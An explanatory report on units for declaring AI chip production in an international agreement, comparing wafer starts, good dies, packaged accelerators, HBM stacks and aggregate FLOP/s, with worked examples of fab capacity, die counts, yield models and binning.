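# Units for declaring AI chip production capacity in an international agreement

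## What would a state be declaring when it declares AI chip production?

AI chips are integrated circuits specialised for training and running AI models. Data centres hold them by the thousand. In 2024 Nvidia, the dominant designer, shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s, its most advanced chip that year, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Large AI systems depend on these chips and few companies can make them, so several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor their manufacture. States that joined would have to tell one another what their chip plants make.

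Declarations of this sort have a long history. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties supplied inventories of their capital ships and their tonnage. AI chips have no agreed unit comparable to the ton, and no state has yet made such a declaration about them. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said their understanding on AI concerned human control of military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even that understanding did not appear in a written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control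 of military SI* noted.

A state could declare its AI chip production in any of five units: wafer starts per month, good dies, packaged accelerators, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or aggregate FLOP/s. These units apply to different stages of making an accelerator, the finished chip that does the computing in an AI data centre.

### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

A fab is a plant that forms circuits on wafers, which are thin silicon discs, 300 mm across in advanced plants. Its machines lay down a film of material on a blank wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating through a stencil-like plate called a photomask, and etch away the material that the developed coating leaves bare. They repeat this cycle, with cleaning and polishing in between, through hundreds of steps until the transistors and wiring are complete. Each wafer holds many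 copies of the chip, which are processed together, so it is natural to measure a fab's production in wafers. The industry uses wafer starts per month (WSPM), which can mean either the number of wafers that enter processing each month or the most that could. Some of the processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips, and a wafer start counts the same for either product.

The patterned wafers then usually go to another site, where a saw cuts each one into rectangular dies. IAPS describes the electrical test of the dies as happening after this cut. Many manufacturers also probe the dies while the wafer is still whole, so a record of which dies work can exist before cutting. A good die is one that meets a stated specification in its electrical test, and the share of dies that pass is the yield of this step.

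An accelerator also needs memory close to its logic die, the die that does the calculating. Memory makers produce memory dies in their own fabs, then stack several and connect them vertically through the silicon to form a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These stacks can be counted individually, and they are worth considering as a unit because large HBM capacity is, according to Scher and colleagues, one of the features that distinguish today's AI chips from other chips.

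A packaging plant mounts the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a wiring layer called an interposer. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, calls its version of this process CoWoS. An H100 package holds one large logic die and six stacks, although IAPS notes that two of the three H100 versions ship with only five stacks enabled. A count of the memory in a given number of H100s therefore depends on whether it includes disabled stacks.

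The package then goes through a functional test and a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. A unit that passes both is a packaged accelerator, the first object in the chain that a buyer would recognise as an AI chip. Assemblers mount it on a board and build the boards into servers.

Aggregate FLOP/s is a calculated total that doesn't correspond to any physical object. To calculate it, a state multiplies the number of accelerators of each model by the rate at which that model performs floating-point operations (the arithmetic on which AI systems run), then adds up the results. Scher and colleagues express such totals in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing performance.

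The steps are also carried out by different firms, often in different countries. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement measures in proposed AI agreements, describes TSMC as the maker of almost all advanced logic and the dominant supplier of advanced packaging, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. The choice of unit therefore determines who has to declare. A country with large memory fabs and no packaging plants would report many HBM stacks but no packaged accelerators. If one state declares good dies and another declares the accelerators built from them, adding the two figures counts the same silicon twice.

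### Capacity, output and stock

"AI chip production" can mean a plant's capacity, which is the most it could make in a period, or its output, which is what it made. Both are rates. Discussions of production limits also include stock, the amount a state or company holds on a given day. The usual terms do little to distinguish capacity from output. For example, a figure of 20,000 wafer starts per month may be the number a fab started last month or the most it could start.

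An invented example shows how far they can diverge. Suppose a state holds 1 million accelerators, makes 50,000 a month under a cap, and has plants that could make 200,000 a month. If it leaves the agreement and runs the plants at full rate, its holdings after *t* months are roughly

holdings(*t*) = stock + capacity × *t*

which gives 2.2 million after six months. An observer who knew only the stock and the output would have predicted 1.3 million.

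Under a production cap, states would declare output, because a cap limits what plants make over a year. To give warning of a rapid build-up, they would need to declare both capacity and stock, including unfinished goods. Companies may hold a die bank, a reserve of finished dies awaiting packaging. If a state left the agreement with enough stored dies and HBM stacks, its chip production in the first months would depend on how fast it could package them, and the speed of its logic fabs would matter only later.

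Capacity is also the hardest of the three to determine, because it depends on what would be produced under other conditions. Inspectors can watch output and count stock, but they have to infer capacity from equipment and past performance. A fab that makes phone processors today may be able to switch some of its lines to AI chips, so its capacity for AI chips depends on how much switching one assumes. Scher and colleagues extend their monitoring to plants "potentially producing" AI chips, which covers such fabs but does not settle what figure they should declare.

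A chip register records stock. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to list its clusters of AI chips, with the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors could then check declared output and stock against each other, because the opening stock, plus new output and imports, minus exports and certified destruction, should equal the closing stock. The figures would not balance exactly under the draft, because it lets owners keep groups of chips with a combined performance of up to 16 H100s outside the declared facilities. Inspectors would need to estimate how many chips were in such groups before they could treat a shortfall as evidence of diversion.

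### What the proposals ask for

Article VI of the same draft, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, covers AI chip production. Monitoring would start at fabrication, include HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, and follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate this work, and production would stop wherever tracking proved infeasible. Paragraph 7 would let the treaty's Executive Council limit total annual production of AI chips. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China and make such decisions by consensus, so both would have to agree on the limit and its unit.

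Paragraph 7 names no unit and does not distinguish between capacity, output and stock. Its stated purpose is to prevent a build-up of excess production capacity, but it does this by limiting output, and its last sentence lists preventing stockpiling as an aim. An output limit restrains capacity only indirectly. A company that is allowed to sell fewer chips has less reason to build another fab, but a government that wanted reserve capacity could pay for idle fabs and stay within the limit every year.

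Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods and the exact definitions of AI chips, production facilities and relevant hardware to an unwritten annex. The task is difficult, they explain, because an inspector cannot readily tell from the outside what a chip does or how well it does it. Their provisional definition covers circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which depends on the designer's purpose, something an inspector cannot measure. The draft uses the H100-equivalent to measure the size of installed clusters. It would also be an obvious unit for the annual limit, but no clause applies it to a factory's output.

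*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller quota system. National authorities would allot quotas to chipmakers under an international agreement, modelled on OPEC's coordination of oil output and the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. Manufacturers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. They would log every wafer batch on a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. Checking the ledger against the quota would require a figure for good dies per wafer, because the ledger records wafers and the quota is set in chips.

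A ban avoids much of this. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a moratorium on the production of new AI chips. Because permitted output is zero, inspectors need to establish only whether a fab makes AI chips, not how many. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis see no technological hurdle to verifying that a fab has shut down, for instance by satellite imagery or electricity monitoring. They expect inspection of working fabs to need significant effort before real-world use, where the aim might be to confirm a maximum number of chips or the use of authorised designs only. If a fab went on making phone processors under a ban, inspectors would still have to tell those from AI chips.

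*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes fab inspections to check that plants "have the manufacturing capacity claimed" and that no unauthorised production or distribution takes place, along with inventory audits. One team of inspectors would examine capacity, output and stock in the same visit, and would need different evidence for each.

Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals and found production caps in two, fab inspections in three, some form of production tracking in six and a register of chip locations in seven. They marked no proposal for both caps and fab inspections. This is partly due to how they sorted the measures, since they marked Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for caps but not fab inspections, even though it describes physical audits of chip factories. Still, the counts suggest that researchers have given more thought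 to tracking chips after manufacture than to measuring production.

A more recent plan would make the limit depend on the type of chip. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips capable of training new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the group, gives the example of chips with an approved model's architecture and weights built into the circuit. A single national total, in any of the five units, would be of little use to such an agreement. The agreement would need a figure for each class of chip, and a way to assign a wafer or die to its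 class before it became a finished product.

### Four tests for a unit

The agreement's unit has to track computing power, whatever form the agreement takes. Scher and colleagues regard how fast a chip performs operations as its most relevant property, ahead of memory, because their treaty limits AI training by the number of operations. A count of wafers or chips tracks computing power only if the wafers or chips counted are alike.

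The unit may also change in meaning as chip designs change. IAPS cites a study reporting that the computational performance of AI chips doubles every 28 months. At that pace, a fixed cap on the number of chips would allow twice as much new computing power per year after 28 months, and four times as much after 56. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would slow this growth by restricting research into better AI chips and better ways to fabricate them. An agreement without such a clause would have to revise its cap repeatedly or choose a unit that accounts for performance.

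The third test is whether anyone can check the figure. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors at a factory gate could weigh, or in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. An accelerator is small enough to fit in a coat pocket, so inspectors would have to rely much more on a plant's own records. A unit passes this test if they can compare those records with their own observations.

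The last test is whether checking a declaration exposes trade secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state may believe that the openness it needs to prove compliance also makes it less safe. Chipmakers have a similar commercial worry. If a fab declared both its wafer starts and its good dies for a known chip, any rival who knew the die's size could work out the fab's yield, which manufacturers guard closely.

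## What does a figure in wafer starts per month tell you?

Commercial databases of chip plants use wafer starts per month as their main measure of capacity, so more data is available in this unit than in any other. *The chip landscape*, an analysis of 1,433 plants by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the unit as the maximum number of silicon wafers that a plant can process in a month. This definition does not account for chip type, yield or die size, so converting the figure into a number of chips requires a separate estimate of the working dies on each wafer.

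Fabs also use wafers of different diameters, mostly 150, 200 or 300 mm. To add them together, the OECD converts every figure into 200 mm (8-inch) equivalents by area. A 300 mm wafer has

(300 ÷ 200)² = 2.25

times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so 10,000 starts on 300 mm wafers become 22,500 in 200 mm equivalents. Confusing the two scales leads to large errors. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives about 90,000 WSPM as TSMC's expected year-end capacity for its 2 nm process, and about 40,000 for Intel's Fab 52 once it is fully ramped up. In 200 mm equivalents, the Intel fab also comes to 90,000. A reader who compared that figure with TSMC's unconverted one would conclude that the two were the same size.

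Converting wafer starts to a common size is of little use for AI chips because today's advanced logic and memory fabs all run 300 mm wafers, as the OECD notes in an annex. It also inflates the total by including old plants. After conversion, an old fab that processes 90,000 small wafers of power chips a month counts as much as Fab 52. A declaration would be clearer if it reported only 300 mm wafer starts, without conversion.

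### Several truthful figures for one fab

Even when the wafer diameter is fixed, a fab's owner can truthfully report several different figures. The most familiar reason is that designed capacity differs from actual output. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the US chipmakers' trade body, told the US government in comments on a draft subsidy rule that most fabs do not always run at their full designed capacity. Demand changes from quarter to quarter, new plants take time to ramp up, and some are waiting for machines they have already ordered. A national total also depends on which plants it includes. The OECD counts a fab as "in production" from its first test wafers, and its analysis normally includes 145 research and pilot lines.

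Starts also differ from completions. A wafer spends weeks or months in a fab, so while production is growing, more wafers go in each month than come out. TSMC publishes its revenue from each process but not its wafer counts, so *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates the parts consumed by AI chips, divides the revenue by an assumed price per wafer. For TSMC's 3 nm process, this gives 244,000 completed wafers in the first quarter of 2025 and 302,000 in the second. If each wafer takes about three months to process, the second quarter's wafers entered the fab during the first quarter, and TSMC could have declared either 81,000 wafers a month (completed) or 101,000 (started) for that first quarter. Once production levels off, the two figures differ only by the wafers scrapped during processing.

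Outside estimates are too imprecise to show which number a state has used. For the same quarter, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 215,000 completed wafers from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and suggests that its own estimate may differ partly because it assumes a fixed price.

Capacity in the OECD's sense has to come from a calculation, and its result depends on the product. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Fab Model*, a commercial forecast of equipment demand, links wafers to machines through the layers of the chip. Each layer needs at least one exposure in a scanner, the machine that projects the photomask's pattern onto the wafer, and some layers need more than one. If scanners are what limits the fab, then

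wafer starts per month = (scanners × exposures per hour × hours in the month × uptime) ÷ exposures per wafer

where uptime is the share of the month for which the scanners are available for work.

A hypothetical fab has 10 scanners, each able to make 150 exposures an hour. At 80% uptime, they can make 864,000 exposures in a 30-day month. Product A needs 18 exposures per wafer on these scanners, and product B needs 24.

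| Product | Exposures per wafer | WSPM at 80% uptime | WSPM at 90% uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 48,000 | 54,000 |
| B | 24 | 36,000 | 40,500 |

Product B's extra layers lower the fab's capacity by a quarter, even with the same machines. If the fab splits its wafers evenly between the two products, it can start about 41,100 a month at 80% uptime. Repeating exposures also lowers capacity. If one exposure in 25 is a repeat, the 48,000 for product A falls to about 46,100. SemiAnalysis includes this rework rate, along with throughput and uptime, in its database of lithography machines.

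A real fab has many other kinds of machine, and the kind in shortest supply limits its capacity. A product with more layers reduces the number of wafers the fab can start each month only if it adds work for that kind of machine. The Semiconductor Industry Association says new machines typically process more wafers per hour, so replacing old equipment can also change which kind is the bottleneck.

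The owner of the hypothetical fab could therefore truthfully declare either 36,000 or 54,000 WSPM. A government that wanted its capacity to look small would base its figure on the product with the most layers and a low estimate of uptime. One that wanted credit for a large cut might do the opposite to raise its starting figure. The other parties could not tell from the WSPM figure alone which assumptions a government had used.

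### How existing law defines capacity

US subsidy law addresses part of this problem. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funds chip plants in the United States on condition that recipients do not materially expand their chipmaking in China or other "foreign countries of concern" for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. Enforcing that condition requires a definition of capacity, which *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the final rule from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides in 15 CFR 231.117. The rule measures a fab in wafer starts per year, a packaging plant in packages per year, and a plant that makes blank wafers in wafers per year. Fabs that bond whole wafers together count stacked wafers instead, because each finished stack uses more than one start. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Semiconductor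 manufacturing capacity* (2023), still had this wording in February 2026.

The draft rule measured fab capacity in wafer starts per month. Commenters asked for an annual figure so that one unusually high or low month would not distort the result, and NIST agreed. An AI chip agreement could also use an annual figure, since dividing it by twelve gives the monthly average.

A figure in wafer starts per month can describe a plant as designed or as operated, and the industry argued about which to use. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the draft defined an existing plant by its designed capacity in one sentence and by its capacity on the date of the agreement in the next. The association asked for designed capacity. Under the final rule, the agreement with each company records a baseline for each existing plant, which the Commerce Secretary sets using historical capacity measurements.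 If a plant is still being equipped, the Secretary may record its planned capacity or any lower figure.

NIST then defined the growth subject to the limit, called "material expansion", as an increase of more than 5% over the recorded capacity that results from adding a cleanroom (the filtered hall that houses a fab's machines), a production line or other physical space. Chipmakers had asked for a test of this kind, and NIST accepted that cleanroom space indicates a plant's capacity, does not ordinarily fluctuate as wafer starts do, and is much easier to monitor.

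That makes sense for a subsidy rule meant to deter new plants in China. It would leave a gap in a treaty on AI chips, because a fab can raise its output without adding floor space. In the invented fab, raising uptime from 80% to 90% adds 12.5% to capacity. A floor-space figure would give useful warning of large expansions but could not replace a figure for what the machines can produce.

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to what an AI chip agreement would need. Article II(10) defines production capacity as "the annual quantitative potential for manufacturing a specific chemical", based on the process the plant uses or plans to use. This equals the plant's nameplate capacity, which is its output in one or more test runs under conditions optimised for maximum quantity. If no nameplate figure is available, the state uses the design capacity, a theoretical calculation of the same output.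 A plant with a capacity of less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals does not count as a weapons production facility. States that are destroying weapons production facilities must report each year how much capacity they have destroyed, under verification rules published by the OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty.

Two features of this definition would also work well for fabs. It covers potential output, so a plant running at half speed still declares its full capacity. It also specifies the product and the process, which removes the ambiguity about layers. A fab would declare how many wafers of a named AI chip, on a named process, it could start in a year if it assigned every suitable machine to that chip.

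Test runs would work less well for chip fabs. To demonstrate a large fab's capacity, the owner would have to fill it with one product for months. At Epoch AI's central estimate of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, one month at 40,000 wafers represents $800 million of sales. For a chip already made in volume, the fab's best quarter on record could replace the test run. A phone-chip fab that has never made an AI chip has no such record, so its owner would have to use a design calculation and declare the uptime and exposure counts used in it.

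### The objection that advanced fabs mostly make other chips

The main weakness of a total in wafer starts is that AI chips take up only a small part of advanced logic production, and neither legal model addresses this. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 10% of advanced logic wafers, meaning those made on TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm process families or their equivalents. They also used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and about 90% of the world's HBM by value. Most of the remaining logic wafers became processors for phones, PCs and other products. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four designers combined.

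A shorter Epoch AI analysis of the same year gives about 12% for logic, compared with 10% in the methodology, and over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM. The logic figures differ largely because their denominators differ. The shorter analysis assumes that logic dies are made 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, so it compares 2025's chips with the roughly 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. The methodology assumes 10 weeks and works quarter by quarter, and its estimates for the four quarters of 2025 add up to about 3.8 million wafers. Both percentages come to roughly 400,000 wafers. The two versions also make different assumptions about how much of Nvidia's unfinished stock has already reached packaging.

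The methodology's figures of 10%, 87% and 90% are better to cite because the methodology counts each wafer on completion, which is consistent with the TSMC revenue data it uses to derive supply. They are still estimates based on assumed prices, yields and stocks. They also exclude AI chips from smaller designers, so AI's true share of logic wafers is probably somewhat higher.

Because AI chips account for a low share of advanced wafer starts, the total could stay constant while AI chip production changed a great deal. On Epoch's numbers, the world's advanced fabs completed about 320,000 wafers a month in 2025, of which about 32,000 went into the four companies' AI chips. Switching another 32,000 from phone processors to AI processors would have roughly doubled the supply of AI logic dies without changing the total. The swap would not be exactly one for one, since the products may need different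 numbers of exposures. If a cap required a state to halve its advanced wafer starts, the state could give up phone chips and keep making as many AI chips as before.

The total still has some value as a ceiling, because no state can make more AI logic dies than its advanced wafers can hold. In 2025 actual production was far below that ceiling because packaging and memory held it back. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter, before expansion brought their share down to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Extra logic wafers in early 2025 would therefore have produced dies that had to wait for packaging. The OECD similarly warns about its own database that the growth of advanced packaging makes assessments of wafer capacity alone increasingly incomplete.

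### Declaring by node and by product

States could answer this objection by having each fab declare its starts separately for each process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 5 nm) and for each product within a node. A breakdown by node alone would let states exclude old fabs from the total, but it would not separate AI chips from phone processors, because both use the 3 nm and 5 nm families.

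Existing data could not provide such a breakdown or be used to check one. The OECD's figures come from two commercial sources, the industry association SEMI and the research firm TechInsights, which often disagree about which nodes a company runs. Samsung's website listed eleven logic nodes for its contract chipmaking business, but SEMI recorded only five, two of which were not on Samsung's list. SEMI also assigns each fab a single node, often the most advanced it can run, which tends to exaggerate advanced capacity. Neither source divides wafer starts by process technology. The OECD says China's capacity is probably higher than its estimates, because Chinese chipmakers have little incentive to publish their capacity. An agreement would have to rely on the fabs' own production records, which inspectors could compare with what they see on site.

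Names in nanometres would be a poor basis for the categories. Epoch AI places chips that TSMC markets as "4 nm" in the 5 nm family, and two states could honestly classify the same wafers differently. NIST's definition under US law treats a logic chip as older if it has flat ("planar") transistors with a gate length of at least 28 nm, and as advanced if it has any newer transistor structure. An AI chip agreement would need finer divisions, but it could also define them by physical features.

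Declarations should identify products by design rather than end use. In the CHIPS rulemaking, companies objected that they often cannot trace a chip through distributors and device makers to its final user. NIST replied that the companies could develop ways to do so. Identifying products by design would avoid this dispute, because patterning a wafer requires photomasks for a particular design, so the fab's operator knows which design each wafer carries. The parties would have to agree on which designs count as AI chips.

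Capacities for different products cannot be added together the way actual starts can. The invented fab can start 48,000 wafers of product A or 36,000 of product B, and a declaration that listed both might suggest a capacity of 84,000. A workable declaration would give actual starts for each node and product, and the maximum number of AI-chip wafers the fab could start if it switched over completely. The "potentially producing" fabs in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would then also have a definite figure to declare.

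This much detail compromises confidentiality. Wafer starts broken down by product reveal how much each customer has ordered, and where one company dominates a node, even a national total reveals that company's figures. The OECD publishes its data only at the level of whole economies because industry and the commercial providers would not otherwise co-operate. States might agree to exchange the detailed figures in confidence and publish only totals. NIST allowed something similar in its consultation, where three of the 27 submissions contained proprietary business information and came with a public summary.

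## How many good dies come from one wafer?

A figure in good dies comes closer to a number of AI chips than a figure in wafer starts does, because it leaves out the silicon that a fab wastes. To get from one to the other, multiply:

good dies = wafer starts × wafer yield × candidate dies per wafer × die yield

Candidate dies are all the complete dies on a wafer, and die yield is the share of them that work. Both the number of candidate dies and the die yield fall as dies get larger, and AI chips use some of the largest dies in production. Fabs also scrap some whole wafers during processing. Wafer yield is the share of wafers that finish, and *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, treats it separately from die yield.

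### Fitting rectangular dies on a round wafer

Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, estimate the number of candidates with a common approximation:

N = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. This overstates the count because rectangular dies that cross the wafer's round edge are incomplete. The second term subtracts an estimate of the number of these partial dies, which is the wafer's circumference, πd, divided by the diagonal of a square die, √(2A).

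The H100's logic die measures 814 mm², according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. For a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 86.8 and the edge term is 23.4, which leaves 63 complete dies. The edge term therefore reduces the count by 27%. For a 100 mm² die, about the size of a phone processor, the formula gives 640 complete dies and an edge loss of only 9%.

The formula assumes square dies, no gaps between them for the saw, and circuits printed to the wafer's edge. Epoch AI allows for a 3 mm loss at the edge in its estimates of chip components. If that reduces the usable diameter to 294 mm, the H100's count drops from 63 to 60. The die's proportions and the position of the grid on the wafer can also change the count slightly. These differences should matter little for an agreement, because the fab's operator knows the exact layout and every wafer of that design carries the same number of candidate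 dies.

An outsider who knows only the die's area can use the candidate count as a ceiling on the number of good dies per wafer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) states that 20,000 wafers a month at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". A recent die from Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, has an area of about 665 mm², so a wafer holds 80 candidates. 20,000 wafers therefore hold 1.6 million, which is less than two million even if every die works. The claim would make sense per year instead of per month, since 20,000 wafers a month would give 4.8 million good dies a year if one die in four worked.

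### Estimating the share that works

A die fails if a chip-killing defect, such as a stray particle that breaks a wire, lands on it. The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall independently and at random. The number of defects on each die then follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of dies with no defect at all is

Y = exp(−A × D0)

where D0 is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. The area must be in the same unit, so the H100's die counts as 8.14 cm². At an assumed density of 0.1 per cm², the average die has 0.81 defects and 44% of dies have none, which leaves 28 fully working dies of the 63. At an assumed 0.2 per cm², 20% have none and only 12 dies work fully. Doubling the defect density thus cuts the count by more than half.

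Chipmakers rarely publish defect densities for the processes used for AI chips, so both values are illustrative but plausible. Du and colleagues use 0.10 to 0.20 defects per cm² for a 65 nm process and 0.03 to 0.05 for a 28 nm process, both much older than the processes used for today's AI chips. A second-hand figure for a newer process comes from a Hacker News commenter, who quotes an article by Cerebras, a maker of very large AI chips. The article expects 46 defects on 46,225 mm² of silicon, or about 0.1 per cm².

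The Poisson model has a known flaw. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* reports that it makes badly pessimistic predictions for large chips, because real defects tend to cluster. When the same number of defects crowd onto fewer dies, more dies escape. The usual remedy is the negative binomial model, which lets the expected number of defects vary from die to die:

Y = (1 + A × D0 ÷ α)^(−α)

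The parameter α describes the clustering. A low value means strong clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson result. For the H100's die, with 63 candidates per wafer, the two models give these counts:

| Model | Fully working dies at 0.1 per cm² | Fully working dies at 0.2 per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson (no clustering) | 28 | 12 |
| Negative binomial, α = 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 32 | 19 |
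| Negative binomial, α = 1 | 35 | 24 |

The Poisson and negative binomial models give similar yields when a die has few defects on average, either because it is small or because the process is clean. For a 100 mm² die at 0.1 defects per cm², the Poisson yield is 90.5% and the negative binomial yield with α = 2 is 90.7%. The yields diverge as the expected number of defects per die approaches and exceeds one, as it often does for large AI dies. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* treats clustering as gone once α exceeds 4 or 5. That threshold is too low for an 814 mm² die at 0.2 defects per cm², where the negative binomial model with α = 5 still gives about a quarter more working dies than the Poisson model.

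The choice of model also matters when predicting one chip's yield from another's. Suppose 45% of a fab's 400 mm² dies work fully, and the owner then switches to 814 mm² dies. The Poisson model gives a defect density of 0.2 per cm² and a prediction of 12 working dies per wafer at the new size. The negative binomial model with α = 2 gives 0.25 per cm² and a prediction of 16. A state declaring capacity for an AI chip it had never made could defend either number, so the agreement would have to name the model and its parameters.

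### What a change of die size does

A chip designer can change the number of good dies per wafer by changing the die size, even if the fab changes nothing. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's most capable AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies because an immature process reduces their yield less.

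The table applies the Poisson model to both sizes, with the H100's die and a phone-sized die for comparison. Every figure assumes a 300 mm wafer with no edge loss beyond what the formula already includes.

| Die area | Candidates per wafer | Fully working at 0.1 per cm² | Fully working at 0.2 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 640 | 579 | 524 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 96 | 64 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 41 | 21 |
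| 814 mm² (H100) | 63 | 28 | 12 |

At 0.2 defects per cm², the smaller die triples the number of good dies per wafer, from 21 to 64. Part of that increase comes only from cutting the wafer into smaller pieces, so it is fairer to compare the total area of the good dies. That area is about 14,100 mm² per wafer with the larger die and 25,700 mm² with the smaller, a gain of a little over 80% with no extra wafer starts. Most of the gain comes from yield, which rises from 26% to 45%. Better use of the wafer's edge adds about 7%.

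This gain depends on the assumed defect density and clustering. It shrinks to about 40% at 0.1 defects per cm², and is about 50% at 0.2 per cm² with clustering (α = 2). Huawei's move from the 910C to the 950 also involved a change of supplier. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC. If TSMC's defect density were 0.1 per cm² and SMIC's 0.2, the working silicon per wafer would fall by only about 6% between the two chips, because the smaller die would nearly offset the worse process.

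A cap on wafer starts would not capture gains of this kind or improvements in the manufacturing process. Patel and colleagues write that higher yields can raise SMIC's output of Ascend dies without giving them a larger share of its wafers. They say that SMIC's yields on large dies are poor, and that it devotes relatively little of its advanced capacity to Ascend because smaller phone processors make better business sense. As yields improve, that reason for favoring phone processors weakens, so SMIC may move more wafers to AI chips while also getting more of them from each wafer.

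A cap on good dies would account for both changes, which is the main argument for the unit. But it would also count a 400 mm² die and an 814 mm² die equally. States would then have a reason to make each die as large as possible, up to the lithography limit of about 850 mm², because building accelerators from several small dies would use up their allowance faster for the same computing power. States would therefore need to declare the area of each die design as well as the number of good dies.

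### "Good" depends on the specification

The yield formulas count only dies without defects, and IAPS likewise defines yield as the percentage of chips that are defect-free. But chip companies also sell many dies with defects. They divide a large processor into repeated blocks, switch off the blocks that do not work, and sell the die as a product that needs fewer blocks. The industry calls sorting dies in this way "binning".

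Nvidia's white paper on the H100 shows 144 processor blocks, known as streaming multiprocessors, on the full die. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* lists 132 of them in use in the top version, and a comparison by Wccftech includes a second version with 114 blocks on the same 814 mm² die. Selling dies with some parts unused is an old practice. The software developer Simon Willison gives the example of Intel's two-core Core Duo of 2006, which Intel sold as a Core Solo if one core was faulty.

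Switching off defective blocks can raise the number of saleable dies per wafer. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that half of the H100's die area consists of blocks that Nvidia can switch off, that a defect there disables one block, and that a defect anywhere else ruins the die. At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², a wafer then yields 42 saleable dies, compared with 28 if every defect ruined a die. At 0.2 per cm², it yields 28 instead of 12. In this model, tolerating defects in half the area has the same effect on the count as halving the defect density.

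| Specification for a "good" die | Good dies at 0.1 per cm² | Good dies at 0.2 per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 blocks work | 28 | 12 |
| At least 132 blocks work | 42 | 28 |

*Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this idea. It estimates each core's yield separately, then runs random simulations to find the "effective yield", the share of dies that remain usable once spare cores are counted. Parties to an agreement could use such a model to check whether a declared yield is plausible for a given design, provided the designer disclosed how much of the die can tolerate faults.

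In the simple model, lowering the requirement from 132 working blocks to 114 adds almost no good dies, because hardly any die has more than 12 random defects. Yet Nvidia sells a 114-block version, which Spheron, a cloud vendor, explains as a use for dies that cannot run 132 blocks reliably. Clustered defects could produce such dies, as could blocks that work but run too slowly or use too much power. Nvidia may also sell some better dies as the cheaper version to meet demand. So a die's grade does not show how many of its blocks would work if switched on.

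A declaration in good dies therefore needs a written specification of "good" for each design. Otherwise, a state could apply the strictest test and report 12 good dies per wafer while its factories packaged 28, all without falsifying a test result. The agreement also needs a rule for dies that fail the specified test. A company may store dies with 110 working blocks, which would become good once it launches a product that needs only 100.

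The safest definition of a good die would cover every die that goes from testing to packaging, sale or storage, whatever its grade. The state would list these dies by their number of working blocks and show that it had destroyed all other dies. A narrower definition would suit a cap aimed only at the most powerful chips, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody later reclassified lower-grade dies.

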